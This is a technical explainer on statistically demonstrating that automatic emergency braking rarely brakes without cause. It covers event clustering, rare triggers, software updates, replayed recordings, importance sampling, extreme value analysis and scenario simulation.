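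A distance target makes the error more likely, because miles accumulate fastest where driving is easiest. At an average of 60 mph instead of 30, the ten cars would finish in half the time. But the simplified AEB of Betschinske and Peters would have braked often at intersections and never on motorways. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, warn that each further mile is worth much less when a fleet keeps driving the same quiet highways. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, say "easy" miles threaten the validity of large road-testing campaigns.

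According to Betschinske and colleagues, the test cars have to encounter each relevant condition about as often as customers will, and the manufacturer has to argue that its choice of routes achieves this. Data from deliberately difficult routes therefore need a statistical correction. The right mix of conditions also differs between markets. In many European city centres, bicycles have their own lanes, while in India they mostly share the road with cars.

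Even the right mix gives only an average over customers. At the rates above, a customer who drives 12,000 miles a year entirely on the hard roads would experience unintended braking about once every four years, while one who never uses those roads would experience it less than once every 800 years.

### Events that cluster

The Poisson model also assumes that events are independent and that every car has the same rate. Suppose one car in ten has a slightly misaligned radar and brakes without cause ten times per million miles, while the others never do. The average is still the target of one per million miles, but there is a 35% chance that none of ten randomly chosen test cars has a misaligned radar. A misaligned car may also complete its 300,000 miles without an event, which raises the system's chance of passing to 37%, compared with 5% if every car had the same rate.

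If the manufacturer could repeat this test many times with different cars, the number of unintended brakings would average 3, with a variance of about 11. In the Poisson model, the variance equals the average. Statisticians call variance above that level overdispersion.

They describe the lost information by an effective sample size, which here is the number of independent miles that would be equally hard to complete without an event. A system exactly at the target has a 37% chance of completing 1 million independent miles. The 3 million miles that ten cars drove are therefore worth only 1 million. Using more cars recovers most of the loss:

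| Test cars | Miles per car | Chance that a system at the target passes | Effective miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300,000 | 37% | 1.0 million |
| 100 | 30,000 | 7% | 2.6 million |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 5% | 3.0 million |

Test miles driven on the same routes can miss braking that happens only at particular places. Suppose a system brakes every time it passes under certain bridges, and there is one such bridge per 10,000 miles of road. For customers who spread their driving evenly over the network, the system would brake without cause once per 10,000 miles, a hundred times the target rate. A fleet whose routes cover 2,000 miles of different roads has an 82% chance of encountering none of these bridges. Driving the same routes 1,500 times, to reach 3 million miles, doesn't change that chance.

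Events can also come in bursts. If a fault typically makes a car brake five times before it clears, one event per million miles means one burst per 5 million miles. A system at the target then has a 55% chance of passing the 3-million-mile test, and the manufacturer would need 15 million miles to reduce that chance to 5%.

In all these cases, clustering makes an event-free test more likely without lowering the average rate. An assessor can't measure clustering from such a test because it contains no events. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) suggests that an assessor who sees a long run of successes should consider whether they were correlated. The effect of correlation depends on the software's true reliability, the order of its successes and failures, and the kind of dependence. A manufacturer will usually know none of these well, so spreading the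 miles over many cars and roads is safer than trying to correct for clustering afterwards.

### Triggers that the test never meets

Suppose 1,000 different triggers each cause unintended braking once per billion miles. Together they cause one event per million miles. A test of 3 million miles reveals about three of them. If engineers repair those three perfectly, 997 remain, and the rate falls by only 0.3%.

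Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has made this argument about self-driving cars since 2018. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, compares two cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and a fleet drives a billion test miles. In the first case, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The fleet meets each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers can fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The fleet meets only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

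Both fleets record about 1,000 surprises, so the total doesn't show which kind of system the engineers have. Koopman calls the second pattern a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many kinds of very rare event that together they are common. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warns that with such a tail, driving the car and fixing each failure may never make it acceptably safe.

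An event-free test cannot show whether the triggers of unintended braking have a heavy tail. Koopman put a question mark after the phrase in his slides. His more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that developers of self-driving cars have spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many rare cases to catch them all. Many are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian resting at a junction or a construction worker about to turn the sign to "slow". AEB has a simpler task than a driverless car, but parked cars, curves, bridges and wet roads can also combine in many ways.

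Repairs can fail too. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. The calculation above assumes perfect repairs, so it may even be too optimistic.

However, the mileage test is still valid when the tail is heavy. A system with all 1,000 triggers brakes without cause once per million miles, so it fails a representative 3-million-mile test 95% of the time, even if nobody has listed the triggers. This is an important advantage over methods that start from known hazards. A heavy tail does undermine a manufacturer's assumption that fixing the causes of the events it found has made the system much better.

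Koopman and Wagner describe a validation plan with 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 million miles of road testing. An event that occurs on average once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recordings and a 90% chance of not appearing in the road test. One such event would matter little, but if many are possible, a car could meet one of them far more often than once per 100 million miles.

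### Estimating what remains unseen

The number of triggers that have occurred exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces this idea to Good and Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

For triggers, the reasoning takes two steps. A trigger with rate r is still unseen after D miles with probability e⁻ʳᴰ. If engineers then repair every trigger they have seen, it contributes r × e⁻ʳᴰ on average to the remaining rate. The probability that it has occurred exactly once is rD × e⁻ʳᴰ, which is D times as large. Adding up all the triggers gives

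**Remaining rate ≈ number of triggers seen exactly once ÷ D**

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles during development and records 20 unintended brakings. Four triggers account for 15 of them, and the other five each have a different trigger. Even if the repairs for all nine triggers work perfectly, the estimated remaining rate is five per 10 million miles, or one per 2 million, which is a quarter of the original rate.

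If instead the fleet records three events in 3 million miles, each with a different trigger, the estimate is one per million miles, so the repairs have achieved almost nothing. The method also distinguishes Koopman's two cases. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would occur exactly once in a billion miles, but if there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 recorded surprises would be the only one of their kind.

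The Good–Turing estimate depends on what counts as the same trigger. If engineers count all low bridges as one trigger, they will have fewer triggers seen only once and a lower estimate, but their repair may work for only some of the bridges. The estimate is also very uncertain when the count is small, and it is zero if there were no events, which is too low. For an event-free test, the rule of three already gives an upper bound on the combined rate of all triggers, seen or unseen. Good–Turing estimation is therefore more useful during development than in the final test.

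Two recent methods extend this estimate for AI systems in general. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) counts conditions that never appear in the data and those that appear too rarely to support a conclusion. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound that stays valid if testers check it continually and stop when it is low enough, whereas the ordinary estimate assumes a test of fixed length.

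Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, asked how much recorded driving it takes to contain every type of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in. They treat this as the coupon collector's problem, which is like working out how many football pictures someone must buy to complete an album. They add a hypothetical scenario type, with a chosen probability, to allow for one that nobody has discovered. They then use a computer to draw scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.

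One made-up motorway example has 45 known scenario types and a hypothetical undiscovered type that accounts for one scenario in 10,000. A collection needs 46,561 scenarios to have a 99% chance of including every type. If a collection of 50,000 contains no new type, an undiscovered type that common is therefore unlikely. If the hypothetical type were ten times rarer, the collection would need 512,982 scenarios.

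The first requirement is only about 1% higher than the result of the event-free distance formula, −ln(0.01) ÷ 0.0001, because it depends mostly on the rarest type. By the same formula, a 99% chance of meeting a trigger that occurs once per billion miles requires driving 4.6 billion miles. The method is practical for common traffic situations but not for triggers this rare. The tester must also choose in advance how rare an undiscovered type may be, and the method assumes that scenarios are independent. Hauer and colleagues add that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains.

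### Starting again with new software

The distance driven without an event puts an upper limit on the event rate only for the system that drove it. A software update creates a different system, so under strict statistics the count restarts at zero. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues write in *Certified Control* (2021) that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a system safety mailing list, says only that each update "potentially" invalidates earlier experience.

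Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly. An update to the car's radio probably doesn't affect its braking, but software parts can interact unexpectedly. If the manufacturer can justify how similar two versions are, it can use a prior to give the earlier version's miles partial weight in assessing the new one.

If the ten cars receive new software every month, each version drives about 73,000 miles, and a record of 3 million event-free miles covers 41 versions. The record limits only the average rate across those versions. The newest version, which customers will get, has only 73,000 event-free miles of its own, which rule out only rates above about one per 24,000 miles. If it brakes without cause once per 50,000 miles, twenty times the target rate, it still has a 23% chance of completing its month without an event.

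Testing each version over 3 million miles would take about 410 cars driving for a month. Koopman and Wagner expect full-scale road tests before every update to be unaffordable.

A software update can suddenly change how often a car brakes without cause, as one did in Tesla cars in October 2021. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which Tesla submitted, the company released the update late on a Saturday to customers testing its "Full Self-Driving" beta. Reports of false collision warnings and false emergency braking began the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update where it could, switched off both functions in affected cars, or restored earlier software. It found the cause by that evening, tested a correction overnight and began releasing it on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might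 be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

If each of those cars drove 33 miles on the faulty version, an average day's driving at 12,000 miles a year, there was about one report per 10,000 miles. The figure is rough, because some reports may concern warnings without braking, some customers may not have reported an event, and many cars probably drove less. Even so, it suggests a rate far above one per million miles, and no number of event-free miles on the previous version could have ruled out such a rate on the faulty one.

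The fault also clustered after cars woke from a standby state in which one of two computer chips had been asleep. The update disrupted communication between the chips when the car woke, so the software that interprets video ran irregularly and could calculate wrong speeds for other vehicles. A test fleet might easily miss such a fault because its cars start less often per mile. A customer who drives 33 miles a day in two trips starts the car about every 16 miles, but a test car that drives 240 miles a day in two shifts starts only every 120. The fleet would need more than seven times as many miles to include the same number of starts.

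One night of testing couldn't have shown statistically that the corrected version met a target of one event per million miles. A thousand cars driving for 12 hours at 30 mph would cover only 360,000 miles. Tesla relied instead on the fact that its engineers could reproduce the fault at will with the old version and couldn't reproduce it with the new one. That is good evidence that they had removed this fault, but not that the update was free of new ones.

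### Replaying old drives

Betschinske and colleagues say that replaying old drives with new software is common in the industry. If only the software has changed, and the engineers have shown that replay reproduces what the software would do in the car, they don't need a separate road test for every version.

Replaying recorded drives through new software works unusually well for testing unintended braking, because AEB does nothing until it brakes. Until its first command, the new software would have left the car on its recorded path and received the same sensor data. Engineers can therefore compute the first false command without modelling how the car or the traffic would have reacted. This is not true of software that steers all the time, because it might soon have moved the car off the recorded path and changed the sensor data.

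At 30 mph, the 3 million miles correspond to 100,000 hours of recordings. A thousand computers could replay them at normal speed in about four days, compared with almost three and a half years for the ten cars. Engineers can also run two versions of the system on the same recordings, so differences in roads or weather can't explain a difference in results.

After the first braking command in a replay, the recording no longer matches what would have happened. The replay system that Wang and colleagues built at Li Auto follows the recording until automatic emergency braking (AEB) triggers, then simulates the car's braking while other road users continue along their recorded paths without reacting. This is enough to count false braking commands, but not to determine whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

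If the original car's automatic emergency braking (AEB) slowed the car during a recording, the data that follow are wrong for a new version of the system that would not have braked. Betschinske and Peters point out that the recorded driver's own braking also makes it harder to judge whether a computed braking command was justified.

Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt, computer scientists in Munich, object to using recorded drives as tests of automated driving. They argue that the same recording may be a good test for one system and irrelevant for another. For example, a recorded lane change into a small gap tests a system that would attempt it, but not one that would stay in its lane. They also argue that replaying recordings is generally no better than testing at random. The first argument is weaker for automatic emergency braking (AEB), because the driver chooses the path. The second matters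 when looking for faults, but estimating a rate per mile requires a random sample of ordinary driving.

Li Auto tested for false activations on 6,000 hand-picked scenes that were safe but misleading, each 15 seconds long, for a total of 25 hours. Wang and colleagues measured how much speed the car lost to false braking, which averaged 2.3% per scene with the new software and 3.8% with the older rules. This suggests that the new software brakes less, or less hard, in such scenes. But it doesn't give a rate per mile, because nobody knows how many miles of ordinary driving the 25 hours represent.

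### When the recordings no longer fit

A new camera or radar changes what the software receives, so the old recordings may no longer be valid. Betschinske and colleagues note that a sensor with a different resolution may detect different objects, that the same sensor may perform differently when mounted elsewhere on the car, and that the vehicle's vibration can affect the measurements. They still require a full road test after a hardware change.

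The researchers found no published method for checking whether old recordings are valid for new hardware. In 2021 a company announced a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but the researchers could find no details of how it works. Without a validity check, a false detection that only a new radar would make could be missing from every converted mile.

If the fleet stored raw camera images and radar echoes, engineers can replay the whole chain from detection to braking. If it stored only lists of detected objects, they can test new path prediction or a new threshold, but not new detection software. Li Auto's braking software takes such lists as input, so replaying old lists through it would not reveal errors in a later version of the detection software.

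Replay on a laboratory computer can also miss faults that depend on the car's own hardware. The Tesla fault appeared only after a chip in the car had woken from standby, and replaying recordings of ordinary driving would probably not have reproduced it. Running the new software in real cars without letting it brake, as Li Auto did for 10 million km, is a better way to catch such faults. As in replay, the software can't affect the car's path, but it runs on the car's own sensors and chips in current traffic.

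Recordings age even if the hardware stays the same. Betschinske and colleagues note that traffic changes, so older data may be less relevant to a system about to go on sale. There is no standard rule for how quickly recorded miles lose relevance. A cautious manufacturer could keep adding new recordings and check whether false braking is more common in them than in the old ones.

### Testing on the same recordings again and again

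Suppose engineers replay 3 million recorded miles, find three unintended brakings and fix their causes. They then replay the same miles, and the new version has no unintended brakings. Its rate would be below one per million miles at 95% confidence, according to the formula. But if the three events came from a thousand triggers that each occur once per billion miles, the fixes removed at most three of those triggers and the true rate has barely changed.

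Even a version that braked without cause 30 times in the recordings, ten times the target rate, could pass in the same way if engineers repaired all 30 events. The repaired version would be certain to pass on these recordings, even if it still braked without cause almost as often on new roads. Once engineers have used a recording to tune the software, an event-free replay shows only that the repairs work on that recording.

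The same thing can happen unintentionally when software learns from data. Koopman and Wagner call it clearly undesirable to train a system on the data meant for its safety validation, but they expect that developers may do so by mistake. Li Auto used timestamps to exclude its test scenes from training, but the training data could still include a bridge from a test scene, recorded on another day. Since false braking can cluster at particular places and in particular cars, it would be safer to separate the recordings by road and vehicle as well.

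Even sealed recordings become weaker evidence if a manufacturer tests many versions on them, because each attempt is another chance for a bad version to pass by luck. A second attempt could take years on the road but takes days with replay, so a manufacturer can easily make dozens.

A manufacturer that tests several versions can limit the risk of passing a bad one by fixing the number of attempts in advance and making each test stricter. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten attempts, each attempt can have a risk of at most 0.5%, which requires 5.3 million event-free miles instead of 3.0 million. For 100 attempts, the requirement rises to 7.6 million. The manufacturer can reuse the same recordings for every attempt, as long as the engineers learn only that a version failed, not where it braked.

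That condition is hard to keep, because engineers want to examine false braking events. Once they have examined one, they can fix how the system handles that event without improving the system elsewhere. The manufacturer should then move the recording to the development data and replace it with miles that the engineers have not seen. If the engineers examine all 5.3 million miles, the ten cars will need about six years to replace them.

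## Ways to need fewer road miles

Ten test cars need almost three and a half years to drive 3 million miles, so manufacturers look for evidence that takes fewer miles to collect. In June 2025, Betschinske and colleagues surveyed the methods researchers have proposed, using AEB as their example. They found none that can fully replace road testing, and none that is both broadly accepted and fully developed.

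They rated ten methods on four criteria: whether anyone can calculate the saving, how much the method threatens the result's validity, what engineers still need before they can use it, and whether it works on a black box (a system whose inner workings the tester can't see). They call the ratings subjective. The table shows the ratings for six methods. The other four, which include sequential and Bayesian tests, change the target or the statistics rather than the kind of evidence.

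| Method | Saving can be calculated | Validity | Readiness | Works on a black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the event into steps | good | neutral to good | neutral to good | poor to good |
| Redundant sensors | good | neutral | good | poor |
| Extreme value analysis | good | poor to good | neutral | poor to good |
| Difficult routes | poor to good | poor | poor | neutral to good |
| Old recordings for new hardware | good | neutral | poor | poor |
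| Scenario tests | neutral to good | neutral | neutral | poor to good |

Continental, a car-parts supplier, funded the survey, and two of the six authors worked there. The conclusion that nothing replaces road testing is more credible because a supplier would gain from shorter tests. The authors' view that research on splitting and extreme value analysis is particularly important calls for more caution, because the two lead authors had proposed versions of both methods in 2024.

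### Splitting the event into steps

Before AEB brakes without cause, its software has to make a false collision prediction, an internal forecast of a collision that would not have happened. Most such predictions disappear before the car brakes. The rate of unintended braking is therefore a product:

**rate of unintended braking = rate of false collision predictions × chance that one causes braking**

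*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) developed this kind of splitting for the opposite fault, failing to detect an obstacle. ISO later adopted it in Annex C of ISO 21448. In the paper's example, a car drives along a straight road where stationary objects sometimes appear. To show that the car hits fewer than one object per 100,000 km, it is enough to show that objects appear less than once per 100 km and that the car fails to detect fewer than one in 1,000 of them.

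Each of the two results may be wrong, and at worst the two risks add up. If each result has 97.5% confidence, the product has at least 95% confidence.

For a target of one collision per million km at 90% confidence, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that about 26,500 km of road data and 15,900 encounters with objects could be enough, while a direct test would take at least 2.3 million km. Their figures assume that objects appear, and that the car misses them, half as often as the limits allow. Each part of the test then has an 80% chance of success.

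But if the road has one object every 2,000 km, as in this example, a car would have to drive 32 million km to meet 15,900 of them. This method saves road mileage only because engineers can put objects in front of the car on a test track or in a laboratory.

The software also checks each object many times as the car approaches. These checks are not independent, so Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the checks together are no better than the best single one. To prove a system unsafe, they instead assume that the failures are independent.

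They treat unintended braking as a mere annoyance in their example, but they explain how to include it. Engineers would estimate how often each known trigger occurs and how often the car brakes when it does. They warn that for a black-box system, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for an unlucky combination of conditions.

The version for AEB that Betschinske and colleagues describe needs no list of triggers, because it counts false collision predictions whatever their cause. A system that makes one false prediction per 100 miles meets the target of one unintended braking per million miles only if fewer than one in 10,000 of these predictions causes braking. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 false predictions without braking, and the fleet would again have to drive 3 million miles to collect them.

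The method therefore saves no miles if all the data come from the new car's own road test. Betschinske and colleagues report a similar result from simulations, and suggest running the new software on recordings from earlier vehicles. In the example, the ten new cars could drive 100,000 miles in six weeks and produce about 1,000 false predictions, enough to estimate their rate quite precisely. To keep 95% confidence overall, the old recordings would have to provide about 39,000 false predictions without braking.

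That works only if the false predictions in the recordings are like those in the new car. Suppose a new radar produces false objects that last longer, so that one false prediction in 1,000 causes braking. The car would then brake without cause once per 100,000 miles, ten times the target rate, and the old recordings would not reveal it.

### Sensors that have to agree

A system that brakes only when two sensors detect the same obstacle should rarely brake for one that isn't there. Suppose a radar and a camera each report a false object once every 10 hours, for one second each time. If their errors are independent, two false objects overlap whenever one begins within a second of the other. This happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 2/3,600 times per hour, or about once in 180,000 hours. At 30 mph that is one false braking per 5.4 million miles, which is well within the target. A few hundred hours of driving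 would be enough to measure how often each sensor reports a false object.

If 1% of the false objects have a cause that affects both sensors, both will report the same false object once in 1,000 hours, or every 30,000 miles, which is 33 times the target rate. The system can meet the target only if no more than about one false object in 4,000 has a shared cause.

Showing this by counting would take about 12,000 false objects with none shared between sensors, or about 120,000 hours of driving. That is more than the 100,000 hours the original road test takes. The saving therefore depends on having another reason to believe that the errors are independent, and data from each sensor alone can't provide one.

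Part of the reason is physical. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that lighting determines what a camera records but should hardly affect a lidar, which measures distance with its own laser. For a given scene and weather, the two sensors' remaining errors should be almost unrelated. However, the scene itself can cause sensors to err together, for example if a steel plate also looks like an obstacle to the camera.

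Berk and colleagues, whose work from 2017 to 2019 the survey describes, include this dependence when they derive requirements for single sensors from a requirement for all of them together. They compare a binomial model, which treats sensor errors as independent, with a beta-binomial model, which doesn't. If each of two sensors is wrong with probability p, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the beta-binomial model gives

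**P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)**

If p is one in 1,000 and errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong together one time in a million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises that to 11 times in a million. The formula shows how much dependence increases joint errors, but using it requires a value for ρ.

Requiring both sensors to agree also makes the system miss more real obstacles. If each sensor independently misses 1% of them, a system that brakes only when both detect an obstacle misses about 2%. If either sensor alone could trigger the brakes, the system would miss only one obstacle in 10,000, but the car might brake for a false object every five hours.

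If errors were independent, a two-out-of-three vote among such sensors would accept a false object only once in 60,000 hours, or 1.8 million miles, and miss only three real obstacles in 10,000. But it requires a third sensor, and it would still fail when a shared cause made two sensors err together. Betschinske and colleagues think a fully independent second channel for something as complex as AEB is usually neither affordable nor desirable, so the method mostly applies to parts of the system. The tester also needs to know the system's internal design, since a simplified model could leave out a shared cause.

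### Extrapolating from near-events

Extreme value analysis uses the moments when something almost went wrong. Civil engineers use it to decide how high to build a sea wall. From ten years of sea levels, they estimate the level the sea will exceed only once in a hundred years.

For vehicles, engineers need a measure of how close the car is to the event at each moment, and the value at which the event happens. They keep the peaks above a threshold u, fit a curve to them and extend the curve to that value. The usual curve is the generalised Pareto distribution:

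**rate above x = rate above u × (1 + ξ(x − u) ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)**

The scale σ describes how quickly near-events become rarer above the threshold. This decline speeds up when the shape ξ is below zero and slows down when ξ is above zero. When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ).

Suppose a closeness measure reaches 1 when the car brakes without cause. In 100,000 miles, 200 near-events exceed 0.6, and σ is 0.05. The estimated rate of unintended braking then depends on the shape:

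| Shape ξ | Estimated miles per unintended braking |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4.9 billion |
| 0 | 1.5 million |
| 0.1 | 180,000 |

Two hundred near-events are too few to distinguish these shapes reliably. The best estimate might be one event per 1.5 million miles, which meets the target, but the data would also be compatible with a rate more than five times the target. A lower threshold would supply more near-events, but they would include more ordinary driving, which may not follow the same curve.

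*On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) tested the method on collisions rather than unintended braking. It used data from 250,000 km (about 155,000 miles) of ordinary driving by people, so that crash statistics could serve as a check. If nobody crashes in that distance, the rule of three shows only that the collision rate is at most one per 52,000 miles. The near-collisions supported extrapolating much further. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, also by Åsljung, reports that the resulting estimates were reasonable compared with an estimate from crash statistics for rear-end collisions.

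The threshold still affected the result. When Åsljung fitted the curve to only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. Åsljung's explanation was that they were trained test drivers. That is plausible, but crash statistics for the general public can't show which threshold gave the right answer for these drivers.

The study covered only rear-end collisions and did not examine how sensor errors affect the estimates. The second limitation is more serious for unintended braking, because sensor errors are among its main causes.

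### What counts as close

The choice of closeness measure can change the answer even more than the choice of threshold. Suppose one car is 10 metres behind an obstacle and closing at 5 metres per second, and another is 40 metres behind and closing at 20. Both have a time to collision of 2 seconds. To stop in time, the first car must brake at 1.25 metres per second squared and the second at 5. If both can brake at 8, the first needs 16% of its braking capacity and the second 63%. Engineers call this share the brake threat number. When it exceeds 100%, braking can no longer prevent the collision.

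In *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung compared a measure related to the collision itself with one related to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable. The second gave more robust results. In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017) confirmed this on the larger set of drives. They also tried three automatic ways of choosing the threshold, and all three gave plausible values.

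Even a good type of measure can give different results depending on how it is calculated. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung (2022) simulated other cars cutting in and calculated the brake threat number in two ways. The first assumed that each car's acceleration would stay constant, and the second used how the cars moved afterwards in the simulation. The second gave a quarter as many failures as the first. A manufacturer that chose its measure after seeing such results could make its car appear four times as safe.

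Recent work has extended the method but has not settled these choices. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) covers applications to near misses recorded by drones, street cameras and automated vehicles. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the method to near misses in simulated traffic. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) applied the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars, combined several criteria to choose the threshold, and estimated the mean time between failures with confidence intervals. These intervals account for uncertainty in the fitted curve, but not for the possibility that the measure is unsuitable.

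One check is whether the curve predicts near-events that have already happened. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) did this at six sites with data from Waymo's cars, using near misses with 0.2 to 0.9 seconds to collision. The estimates were higher than the observed counts at most sites, but too low for the milder near misses. A curve that fits imperfectly within the range of the data deserves less trust when it is extrapolated beyond that range.

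### Near-events for automatic braking

For AEB, the relevant measure is how close the system came to braking without cause. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (Schrimpf, Betschinske and Peters, 2024) proposes a measure of how close the system is to intervening at each moment of a drive. In the simplified AEB of Betschinske and Peters, for example, a false collision prediction has to last more than 0.3 seconds before the car can brake. One that lasts 0.25 seconds is a near-event that an ordinary road test would not record.

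Someone then has to judge whether braking would have been false in each near-event. An extreme value curve fitted to the near-events where it would have been false would give the rate of unintended braking. Schrimpf and colleagues derived and demonstrated the measure but left validation of the whole approach to later work. The survey also describes a related 2024 US patent by Stellet and colleagues, whose method compares the system's assessment of danger with a reference assessment and extrapolates from the difference.

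Both approaches require near-events to have the same causes as the braking itself. That is a reasonable assumption for a guard rail in a curve, where small changes in speed or angle bring the system closer to braking or further from it. It is less reasonable for a radar echo that suddenly appears 10 metres ahead, because the closeness measure might jump from nothing to full braking within a fraction of a second. Thousands of milder near-events at guard rails would not predict how often that happens.

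The measure also requires access to the system's internal calculations, which an outside tester may not have. Even if the extrapolation is wrong, engineers can still examine the near-events and find triggers before any car has braked.

### Driving where false braking is likely

A fleet can also collect more events per mile by choosing difficult roads. ISO 21448 allows a manufacturer to select routes by how critical they are, and to leave out conditions in which the system is inactive. Overrepresenting difficult roads requires a statistical correction, but leaving out miles on which AEB can't brake does not.

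The correction is importance sampling, in which each event counts according to how common its conditions are for customers compared with the test:

**estimated rate = (1 ÷ D) × Σ p(xᵢ) ÷ q(xᵢ)**

The sum runs over the events, D is the test distance, and xᵢ stands for the conditions of event i. Customers drive a share p of their miles in those conditions, and the test fleet drives a share q of its miles in them.

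The system in the earlier example brakes without cause 20 times per million miles on hard roads, which make up 5% of customers' miles, and 0.1 times per million on the rest. If a test fleet drives half of its miles on hard roads, an event there counts as 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1 events, and an event on an easy road counts as 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9. In a million test miles, the fleet would have, on average, 10 events on hard roads and 0.05 on easy ones. The weighted total is 1.1, which is the correct rate per million customer miles.

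This estimate is about as precise as one from 3.9 million representative miles. More driving on hard roads wouldn't help much. A single event on an easy road adds 1.9 to the total, so the fleet still needs enough miles on easy roads to measure how rare such events are.

In a test without events, the saving can disappear. If the manufacturer knows nothing about how the two kinds of road compare, the fleet needs 5.7 million event-free miles to show that customers will experience less than one unintended braking per million miles. This is more than the usual 3 million because the system might brake without cause mostly on easy roads, where the fleet has driven only half of its miles. The requirement falls to 3 million miles if the manufacturer knows that easy roads are no worse than hard ones, and to about 330,000 if it knows that hard roads are 200 times worse, as in the example.

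Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from knowing how much worse the hard roads are. Engineers have to observe false braking to learn this, and what they learn may not apply to the next version of the software. If they reduce false braking in narrow streets, the hard roads might become only 20 times worse, and driving the same hard roads would provide weaker evidence about the rest.

Betschinske and colleagues found proposals for planning such routes, but no study that used importance sampling to reduce a road-testing requirement. They think the main problem is describing a route. Curves, bridges, traffic and weather all affect AEB, alone and together, so p and q have to cover a huge number of combinations. A route may also appear difficult only because of temporary conditions. If low sun caused false braking on a road, more miles there in cloudy weather would not be the difficult miles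 that the calculation assumes.

### Simulated and staged scenarios

Scenario testing replaces long drives with short scenarios, run in a simulator or on a test track. To turn the results into a rate, testers need to know how often each scenario occurs on the road. The survey describes a procedure by de Gelder and colleagues that lists the scenarios the system could encounter, estimates how often each occurs per hour of driving, simulates the system's response, and adds up the expected failures.

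Suppose a car passes under a low bridge every 50 miles. To stay within a limit of one unintended braking per million miles, it can brake at no more than one bridge in 20,000, even if it never brakes without cause anywhere else. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 60,000 passes without braking. That would take 3 million miles on the road, but a single computer could simulate the passes in about a week if each took ten seconds.

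The simulated passes are valid only if the simulated radar receives the same kinds of echo as a real one. If the real car brakes at one bridge in 5,000 but the simulator produces the misleading echo only a hundredth as often, the simulated car brakes at one in 500,000. It would then have an 89% chance of passing, although the real car would brake without cause every 250,000 miles because of bridges alone. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the limited realism of sensor, environment and vehicle models currently restricts full simulation, and even small inaccuracies can greatly change the outcome. Adding virtual objects to real recordings has the same problem.

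On a test track, the car uses its real sensors, and testers don't need access to its software. They can set up a rare event many times a day, but they can't repeat the weather, and the surroundings are much simpler than real traffic. A track is therefore best suited to checking whether a fix works for a known trigger of needless braking, such as a steel plate.

### Searching for failures

Most random simulation runs produce scenes that the system handles easily, so many researchers steer the simulator towards failures. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) trained a learning algorithm to control a pedestrian at a crossing. The algorithm earned a reward whenever the approaching car came closer than a calculated safe distance, so it learned to create dangerous scenes. It ran up to 10,000 of them against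 a simple collision avoidance system.

Karunakaran and colleagues then calculated the share of scenes that the system had handled safely. Their method is a good way to find weaknesses, but this share does not estimate safety on the road, because they did not reweight the scenes by how often they occur there. The pedestrian could move at up to 10 metres per second, about the pace of an Olympic sprinter, and a scene with a pedestrian that fast counted as much as an ordinary one. Longer training would probably have produced more dangerous scenes, and so a lower share, even with the same braking system. The experiment also left out uncertainty in the car's sensors, and it tested necessary braking, not false braking.

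Subset simulation, which Åsljung studied, takes the frequency of scenes into account from the start. It begins with random scenes drawn with realistic frequencies, keeps the 10% that came closest to failure, and generates similar scenes that follow the original frequencies within that more dangerous region. After several stages, many of the scenes are failures. The probability of failure is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so a failure with a chance of one in a million takes about six stages that each keep 10%. With 1,000 scenes per stage, that is about 6,000 runs instead of several million.

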